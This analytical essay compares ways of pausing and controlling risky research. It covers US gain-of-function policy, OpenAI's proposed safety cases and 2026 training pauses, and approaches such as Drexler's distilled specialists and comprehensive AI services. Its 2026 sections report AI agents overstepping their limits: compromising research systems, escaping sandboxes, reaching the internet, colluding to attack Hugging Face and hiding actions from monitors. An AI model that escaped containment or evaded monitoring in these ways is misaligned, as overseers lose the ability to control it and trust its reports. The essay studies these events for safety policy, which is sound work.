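In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier for mammals to catch through the air. Such experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. Federal laboratories had reported several accidents that summer, including one in which dozens of staff may have breathed in live anthrax spores. Officials said the pause would last until they had reviewed the risks and benefits, so finishing the review would meet the condition for ending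 the pause, whatever the review found.

The NIH counted 21 projects halted by the pause and made exceptions for ten of them. Some of the exempted projects adapted the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments, which is hard to do without a suitable animal. The pause therefore delayed work on defences as well as dangerous research.

When the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, nobody had shown that the experiments were safer than in 2014. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy hired by the NIH, had too little data on accidents to calculate absolute risks, so it mostly compared the experiments' risks with those of work on natural strains. Francis Collins, the agency's director, argued that the research helped scientists prepare for viruses that evolve quickly. Officials had in effect decided that the knowledge was worth the risk, provided each project was reviewed first.

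A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the proposed experiments. It had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. The panel worked in private, and the public learned only from a report in *Science* in February 2019 that it had approved new bird flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams.

In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump stopped the work again. *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (Renz, 2026), a newsletter article by an opponent of the research, points out that the order suspended federal funding for domestic work but did not ban it. The suspension was to last until the White House science office had written a new policy, which was due in 120 days but took more than 14 months.

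According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the policy released on 28 July 2026 ends federal funding for experiments that are intended to produce certain dangerous outcomes, or have a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could significantly harm society. Earlier policy relied mainly on lists of germs, but this one can apply to any biological agent. Projects that might fall under the ban, but don't clearly do so, can still be funded after an independent body reviews them. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the change because no list can cover everything that biologists might do. He notes that the seven prohibited categories include experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and that a footnote adds mirror organisms.

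Other scientists doubt that anyone can tell in advance what the policy forbids. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general, while Renz believes it allows dangerous work to continue under licence. Scientists can read the policy so differently because so much depends on how the reviewers interpret "significant" harm.

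The United States has funded, paused, reviewed, approved, suspended and prohibited much the same experiments within 15 years. These shifts had little to do with new evidence about the experiments' danger and more to do with laboratory accidents, changes of government and a pandemic whose origin people still dispute.

### Safety cases for training runs

A developer can also ask to proceed by making a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers write one before each frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

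The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three things such a case would cover. The first is alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Developers would check the tasks and the automatic graders so that the model is not rewarded for cheating. They would keep its written reasoning hidden from the graders, because a model that loses marks for admitting a bad intention may learn not to mention it. They would also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if that rate passed a set limit.

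Developers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandboxes and every service the model can reach, then fix the weaknesses they find. This partly addresses the problem that a sandbox tested against one model may not contain the next. An automatic system would monitor the run and alert a person on call, and the transcripts would go into storage where nobody can alter them.

Several senior people would have to approve the safety case, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each of them could veto the training run, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

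OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for a training run is especially hard to write because the finished model does not exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models and partly trained versions of the new one, whereas an aircraft engineer can test the wing that will fly. The proposal also does not cover the model's use by staff and customers after training.

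Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments that work through a list of known risks. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and count an attempted violation as an incident even when a barrier stops it. Counting these attempts would take little effort and would give developers many more warnings to learn from.

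By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but they don't require outside approval.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

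OpenAI had already stopped and restarted work several times that summer. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains most of what happened from then until 18 August.

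| Date of the pause | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Code execution by a more limited route, restored fairly quickly | Each kind of work had to meet new security controls | Case by case, with much still on hold on 18 August |
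| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research that met the new controls | None published beyond stronger security and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller runs and tests | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| From 20 September | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their use with tools | Attempts by AI agents to break out, to test the defences | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October |

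The August measures partly followed a rule OpenAI had set in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" level, and during development for models that reach "Critical". On 7 August the company decided that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, so it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

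OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore have an hour to act even if everyone followed the procedure. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, an expense that a competitor without such a system avoids.

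The September pause lasted 11 days. In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that agents its staff had set to attack the defences escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut training off from the internet. It said it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a capable agent could find one with some effort.

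OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

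The pause was useful because it exposed real faults. But the condition for ending it was OpenAI's own confidence, so nobody else could tell whether the company had waited long enough. If METR or Redwood had been there to watch, they could have judged a more specific condition, such as a set number of attacks by the strongest available model without an escape.

### Limits that last too long or end too early

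A temporary limit can last indefinitely if nobody has to decide when to end it. In 2025 the US government suspended 40 gain-of-function projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In September 2026 虎嗅网 reported that all 40 would stay on hold, while agencies had another 120 days to explain how they would apply the new policy. The researchers, who had not prolonged the suspension, had no way to end it.

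A deadline alone did not help them, because the government missed it without any consequence. The order could have said that after 120 days each project would get its own review, or that projects on treatable diseases would resume. What should happen when a deadline is missed depends on the hazard. A restriction on tuberculosis research can reasonably lapse, but a restriction on making mirror bacteria should stay in place even if the committee reviewing it is late.

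Competition can lead a developer to drop a limit before meeting the condition for lifting it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that if it used this clause, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

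The promise to announce the change is the most useful, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. The promise about overall risk is much weaker. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack, and each of five other companies would add one percentage point by loosening its safeguards. Each could call its share too small to matter, but together they would raise the chance to 15 per cent.

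Shared criteria for lifting limits could remove the excuse of competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards improve. OpenAI's leaders cite the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, starting with their ability to still monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

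The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual pieces of a text (its tokens) the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers can measure it during training, before a model has done anything dangerous, so it could give earlier warning than a test of hacking skill.

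But perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of about 5.9, although neither predicts the passage better. Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction per letter instead of per token on an agreed text. A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the threshold.

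TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. A company under pressure from a rival could therefore cross a threshold early and dispute the measurement afterwards. To prevent that, developers would have to give an outside tester the model and the agreed text before the run that might cross the threshold, and accept the tester's result.

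## How sealed study compares with later ways of controlling AI

An outside tester can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but someone still has to find a way to make it safe. Since 1986, researchers have proposed several ways that rely less on containment, including two from Drexler. They can be compared by what must be true for each to work, who has to comply, and what happens when it fails.

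### Distilling a learner from a risky system

Around 1990 Drexler told Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, about some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI. Minsky suggested that he write them up, and he eventually did. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015) deliberately assumes a bad situation, in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, quickly and with no obvious limit. It also assumes that nobody understands what is inside these systems or knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe, but that commercial pressure ensures people will use the technology anyway.

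His proposal is to give the risky system one job, which is to build a learner that knows as little as possible. The work has six steps:

1. Developers go back to a saved early version of the system, from before it caused any concern, and repeat its development under closer control.
2. They have the system rewrite an AI to be as small as possible, on condition that the result can still learn a wide range of subjects. The "MDL" of the title stands for minimum description length, the fewest bits that will specify the learner.
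3. They teach copies of this learner different subjects, using only material they have checked. One copy might become a theorem prover and another a designer of hypersonic aircraft.
4. They can shrink each specialist again, which removes its ability to learn and anything its subject does not require.
5. They restart a specialist from the same saved state for every task, so that it cannot build up a picture of the world from its work.
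6. They connect the specialists into larger systems that people can use.

In an engineering system, for example, one program would discuss and sketch the user's requirements, then pass them on as a technical specification to other programs that generate designs and test them in simulation. Those other programs would never deal with a person directly.

The second step does most of the work. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a later report that repeats the idea, has developers minimise a weighted sum, which can be written as

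*L* + *λR*,

where *L* is the length in bits of the compressed file that builds the learner, and *R* is the computing it uses as it expands into working systems. The weight *λ* is small, so length matters most. Suppose a dictionary takes up 2.5 million bits. A learner that can be taught vocabulary does not need to carry one, so a version with a dictionary is 2.5 million bits too long and loses to a version without. The smaller learner cannot work out the missing words either, because nothing in logic favours English over Chinese or Klingon. The same pressure would remove history, most of biology, and any detailed plan for acting in the world, since such a plan has to contain facts about the world.

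This approach applies the 1986 pairing of sealed study and limited assemblers to AI. Developers do the dangerous work under controlled conditions, and people outside get specialized systems that, like the assemblers, can do only certain things.

The main weakness is that the sum penalises length rather than danger. A tendency to gather resources whatever the task contains no facts about the world and might take only 200 bits. In a learner of 10 million bits, that is 0.002 per cent of the total, so a distillation that stopped slightly above the minimum length could leave it in. If the tendency helped the learner pass its tests, even a perfect distillation would keep it.

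Drexler considers a related objection, that a hostile system might hide its plans inside parts that the learner needs. He replies that a good enough distillation would replace needlessly complicated parts with simple new ones, without anyone having to understand the old ones. This is persuasive only if the distilling system is not hostile too, so the argument depends heavily on the first step, which assumes that AI becomes good at improving AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can arrange for this by starting again. He also concedes that the techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because somebody could combine safe specialists into a system with unrestricted abilities.

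Developments since 2015 have made the proposal harder to carry out. Drexler observed that year that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, because a compact program acquired its content from data. The program behind a language model is still compact, but the model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples comes from training on enormous amounts of text. Researchers have not yet shown how to keep that ability while removing the knowledge the model gained from the text.

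### AI as a collection of services

The 2019 report describes a less desperate situation. Drexler argues that general AI could be a very large collection of services, each performing a task with limited time and resources. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover whatever people want without any single agent that does everything. AI still improves AI, but through a research process that people gradually automate, and no system has to rewrite itself.

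Drexler's standard example is translation. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk with the same title as the report, describes a translator as a mathematical function that takes in a string of characters and returns another. It would translate better if it knew chemistry, history and human psychology, and it could know more than any person without trying to accomplish anything in the world. This relaxes the 2015 scheme, which kept each specialist ignorant of most subjects, because a service may now know a great deal as long as its task is bounded.

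Drexler also forecast in the report that competitive AI "will not be boxed". Many groups develop AI, and anyone who has a program can run it many times for different purposes, so he expected far more AI to exist outside any one box than inside it. He treated the picture of a single AI inside a box with people outside as an idealisation. He argued that developers should instead have systems of similar ability, trained on different data for different purposes, check one another.

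The forecast is about AI as a whole, so a box can still be useful for testing one new model. The forecast also measures total capacity, which matters less than the skill of the best attacker when the danger is a new kind of break-in. Anthropic held its Mythos model back for about four months in 2026 while it was ahead of its rivals, although the rest of the world's AI certainly had more total capacity.

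Later events have counted against two other expectations in Drexler's report. He thought that AI developers would study, avoid or tolerate unexpected failures but would not ignore them. In 2026, however, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were escaping from tests. Drexler also thought that developers could easily prevent collusion between AI systems, but OpenAI's agents colluded to attack Hugging Face. The attack does not refute his scheme, because he wanted diverse systems and these agents had a common origin. But only a few companies make the most capable models, which limits how much diversity a developer can obtain.

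The attack is stronger evidence against the idea that a bounded task makes a system safe. Retrieving a flag is a task with a clear end, but that does not restrict how the system does it. Drexler's definition of a service also limits the resources it may use, but for an agent with a computer, a sandbox has to enforce that limit. The services model therefore still needs containment, applied to each service instead of to AI as a whole.

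### Whether AI has developed as Drexler expected

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, argued that the services model needed an update. It takes the report to imply that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Instead, they now train one large foundation model on very general data and then adapt it ("fine-tune" it) to particular tasks.

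The reason is that fine-tuning a shared model takes less compute than training a separate model for each task. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, and training a model to perform adequately takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a separate model for each task would take 10²⁷ FLOP. If fine-tuning a shared model takes a thousandth of the original training for each task, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 90 times less. The post still credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit.

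A commenter on the post disputed even that. He argued that copies of ChatGPT have the same memories and largely the same values, so they have little reason to form factions, and that a world with three big laboratories and three big models is far from Drexler's economy of separate services. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service that did not coordinate with other instances of itself to pursue long-term goals. That was a good reply in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate, though for less than a week. They were more unified than the author expected, but less so than a single mind, since about 500 of the agents in contact with one another took no part in the attack.

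Another comment recalled Drexler saying he could imagine the whole collection of services housed on one floor of DeepMind's building, so his model allows for AI being concentrated in a few companies. The objection to the model is that one trained system now does many of the jobs he expected to be divided among separate services.

Drexler replied to this kind of objection in a June 2025 essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025). He admits he had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become. But he argues that developers increasingly use a general model to direct specialised ones, so that being a generalist is itself a specialised role. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

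He also gives an economic argument. The cost of training a model grows with its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) times the amount of training text. Developers usually increase the two together, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A budget that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, for 10 times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each, for 100 times as many.

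The arithmetic is right but makes specialisation look better than it is. Every small model has to learn language and common sense before it can learn cardiology, so much of the extra capacity would store the same knowledge repeatedly. Drexler's evidence that industry is changing is also thin, since he relied on an AI system's summary without checking it and told readers not to cite its figures. Other researchers share his preference for specialisation, including Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the idea of general intelligence. A blog post, *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), features a 2026 paper in which LeCun and three colleagues question, in the abstract, whether even humans are truly general. Their argument is about what developers ought to build, and the leading companies still sell general models.

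Biomni's parts are arranged as Drexler describes, but this arrangement does less to restore the safety he hoped for. In 2015 no component was supposed to have both broad knowledge and the ability to plan, but the language model that directs Biomni's tools needs some of each. Drexler suggests restricting what such a model knows by filtering its training data and controlling its access to outside sources. He also warns that a model specialised in directing others could control enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own. A capability threshold applied to each model separately would miss such a model.

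His view has changed markedly since 1986. He now thinks that constraining AI's development is becoming a less promising way to make it safe as training gets cheaper and people combine small models. He would rather use AI to build better security.

### Making the system want the right things

Alignment research tries to remove the danger from the system itself. A model that has the aims its developers intend, and holds to them under pressure, can be very capable without harming anyone. This approach suits a technology whose useful and dangerous abilities overlap. For example, an aligned model could find the flaws in a hospital's software and use that knowledge only to help the hospital.

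Alignment requires developers to teach a model the right aims and then check that it has learned them. Every developer of a sufficiently powerful model has to succeed, because one company's well-behaved model does not restrain another's. Failure would also be hard to notice in time, since people would probably discover that a model was badly aligned only after giving it access and responsibility.

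In his 2018 talk, Drexler suggested training a model on text and video to predict what people would think of an action, including whether they would disagree about it. A planning system could consult this predictor before acting. He noted that people would have other reasons to build it, such as selling products and influencing voters.

Anthropic's tests show the limits of using predicted disapproval as a safeguard. The model that published malicious software could already predict disapproval, but it convinced itself that the internet was simulated. A separate predictor would not have helped if the model had described the action to it as a simulated exercise, because the predictor's accuracy depends on the description it receives.

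Alignment also leaves open whose wishes the system follows. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a perfectly obedient but extremely powerful AI could do great damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. He sees the basic problem as how much power the technology gives its users. Drexler similarly worried less about whether companies would make aligned AI than about whether the companies themselves were aligned with everyone else. Having aligned models refuse such users, as developers might propose, would leave developers to decide whom to refuse and would not stop a government that trains its own model.

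The most ambitious version would put one well-meaning AI in charge of the world. Drexler objects that nobody can define human values in a way that people would generally accept, that nobody could build a system that others would trust to apply them, and that powerful states would probably attack first if they saw it coming. These are good reasons to reject an AI ruler, but they don't count against training a model to refuse to hack hospitals, which requires much less agreement about values.

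### AI that does not act

Another approach is to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. In 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

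Drexler's translator is a similar kind of system. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured procedures without autonomous agents. But he does not want to abolish agents. In his 2018 talk he accepted that self-driving cars are agents and that people will want many more. His concern was the scope of their work. He thought people in charge would keep strategic decisions for themselves, because strategy moves slowly enough for them to choose among the options an AI gives them.

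A system that only predicts is easy to turn into one that acts. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate the result of each, carry out the one with the best predicted result, and repeat. A more accurate predictor would make this agent better. One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* noted that people were already trying to make GPT-4 act by itself, and companies have since started selling systems that do this.

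Non-agentic AI therefore works only if its owner controls how people use it. A company that offers the model over the internet could limit how many related questions a customer asks, or look for patterns that suggest an automatic loop. It could do neither if it published the model. The failure is less sudden than with a badly aligned agent, because somebody has to build the loop or follow a harmful answer, but many people would have a reason to build the loop.

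Developers can also watch an AI system they do not trust and stop it when it misbehaves, but this works only as long as the watchers recognise misbehaviour in time.

### Speeding up the defences

Differential technological development, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that defences come before the dangers they are meant to stop. Nielsen's example is a missile shield, which has very different effects depending on whether countries build it before or after many of them have long-range missiles.

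The approach can work together with a limit. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in *A* months and its defence needs *D* months of work at the present pace. If extra money makes the defensive work *s* times as fast, and a limit delays the danger by *w* months, the defence is ready in time when

*D*/*s* ≤ *A* + *w*.

If *A* is 24 months and *D* is 36, the work has to go 1.5 times as fast without a delay, and 1.2 times as fast with a six-month delay. A modest limit and a modest increase in funding can therefore be enough together when neither would be enough alone, provided the defence is possible and the estimates are roughly right.

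Drexler's 2019 report applies this to superintelligent agents that do not share human values. Before such agents exist, teams with very capable AI services would design attacks and defences against each other. The simulations would favour the attackers, and the defenders would get far more resources to leave a wide margin of safety. Governments would then deploy the winning defences early, monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they did not trust, and intervene when necessary. Drexler cites an operating system for which engineers can give mathematical proofs as an example of strong security.

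This is essentially the active shield, with AI in place of replicators. It has the same gap, since the contests cover only attacks that somebody has thought of, and Drexler admits that a thorough search would require exploring nearly every possible technology. The surveillance is also close to the universal policing he rejected in 1986. He thinks good design would allow milder measures, but he only sketches them.

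Separating defence from attack may be harder than developing technologies in the right order. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". That is true of some techniques, such as finding flaws in software, but less true of vaccines or provably secure operating systems, which help defenders much more than attackers. Nielsen also considers dangers that no defence could stop, whatever the order of development. He thinks suppressing the research that leads to them is probably the only protection.

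One government or foundation can begin differential development without anyone's permission, which is its main practical advantage. Deploying the defences still requires wide cooperation, because a software patch protects only those who install it. If a defence comes late, people are usually no worse off than if nobody had tried, unless the defensive research helped an attacker.

### Comparing AI with a replicator

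Drexler designed the 1986 plan for replicators, which pose several of the same problems as AI. A thief needs only one copy, because one copy can produce many. Recovering the original does not undo an escape. Attackers may also have a usable tool before defenders can counter it.

AI is easier to contain than a dangerous replicator in one respect, because a copy of a large model needs suitable chips and electricity, whereas a replicator could feed on ordinary organic matter. Nielsen remarks that something like grey goo has already happened at least twice on Earth, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Both changes were very slow by human standards, so they show that replicators can transform a planet, but not that they could do it in days. Somebody could run a stolen model within hours, but only if they had the hardware.

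The clearest difference is that an AI agent can plan. A simple replicator follows its program when it reaches a wall, so engineers who have tested the wall against it know what the next million copies will do. An AI agent can instead look for the person who has the key. Distillation is meant to restore the earlier predictability by producing specialist systems that know nothing about their containment or who controls it.

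Replicators and AI models also differ in how they change. Encrypted instructions would keep a replicator from evolving, and developers can similarly freeze a model's parameters and restart it from the same state for each task. But an agent can pass information to later agents without changing its parameters. The AI Security Institute found that later agents used what an earlier one had left on a public website. Restarting an agent erases only its internal memory, so the fifth step of Drexler's 2015 scheme depends on a container that stops specialists from leaving notes. Anyone who steals a model can also retrain it deliberately and at modest cost, which changes it much faster than mutation would change a replicator.

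The most important difference for the plan is whether people can have the benefits without the dangerous tool. Someone can own a house built by assemblers without having an assembler. Likewise, a mathematical proof or a translated book is useful without the AI model that produced it, so a developer could keep the model sealed and publish the result. But some customers need the ability itself, such as a company that wants an AI to defend its network at all hours. These uses may have no equivalent of a limited assembler, unless alignment provides one by making a capable system unwilling to attack.

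### Which approaches combine

The approaches fail in different ways, which is a reason to use several.

| Approach | What must be true | Who must comply | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed study, with limits outside | The barriers hold and a defence is possible | Everyone able to build the technology | The danger gets out before the defence is ready |
| Distilled specialists and bounded services | The parts stay limited when people combine them | Developers and anyone who combines the parts | The combination acts as an unrestricted agent |
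| Alignment | Developers can teach the right aims and check the result | Every developer of a powerful model | A capable system misuses the access people gave it |
| Non-agentic AI | People can get enough value from answers alone | Developers and everyone who can run the model | Somebody turns it into an agent or follows a harmful answer |
| Differential development | A defence is possible and does not help attackers as much | Funders at first, then everyone who must install the defence | The attack arrives first |

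Sealed study can be combined with all the other approaches because it provides a place to carry them out. Alignment researchers need somewhere to examine a model that may not be aligned, and the early stages of distillation would be reckless outside containment. Non-agentic AI fits especially well because developers could sell answers from a system that does not act while they study agents in containment. This is the nearest practical equivalent of Drexler's limited assemblers and sealed laboratories. A complete halt fits poorly with Drexler's recent proposals because he wants advanced AI to help build defences.

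Combining approaches adds less safety if they can fail for the same reason. Distillation and alignment both require developers to find out what a model has learned, so a model that can deceive its testers could defeat both. Removing network access or capping computation does not depend on the model's honesty, so a developer that combines approaches should include at least one safeguard of this kind.
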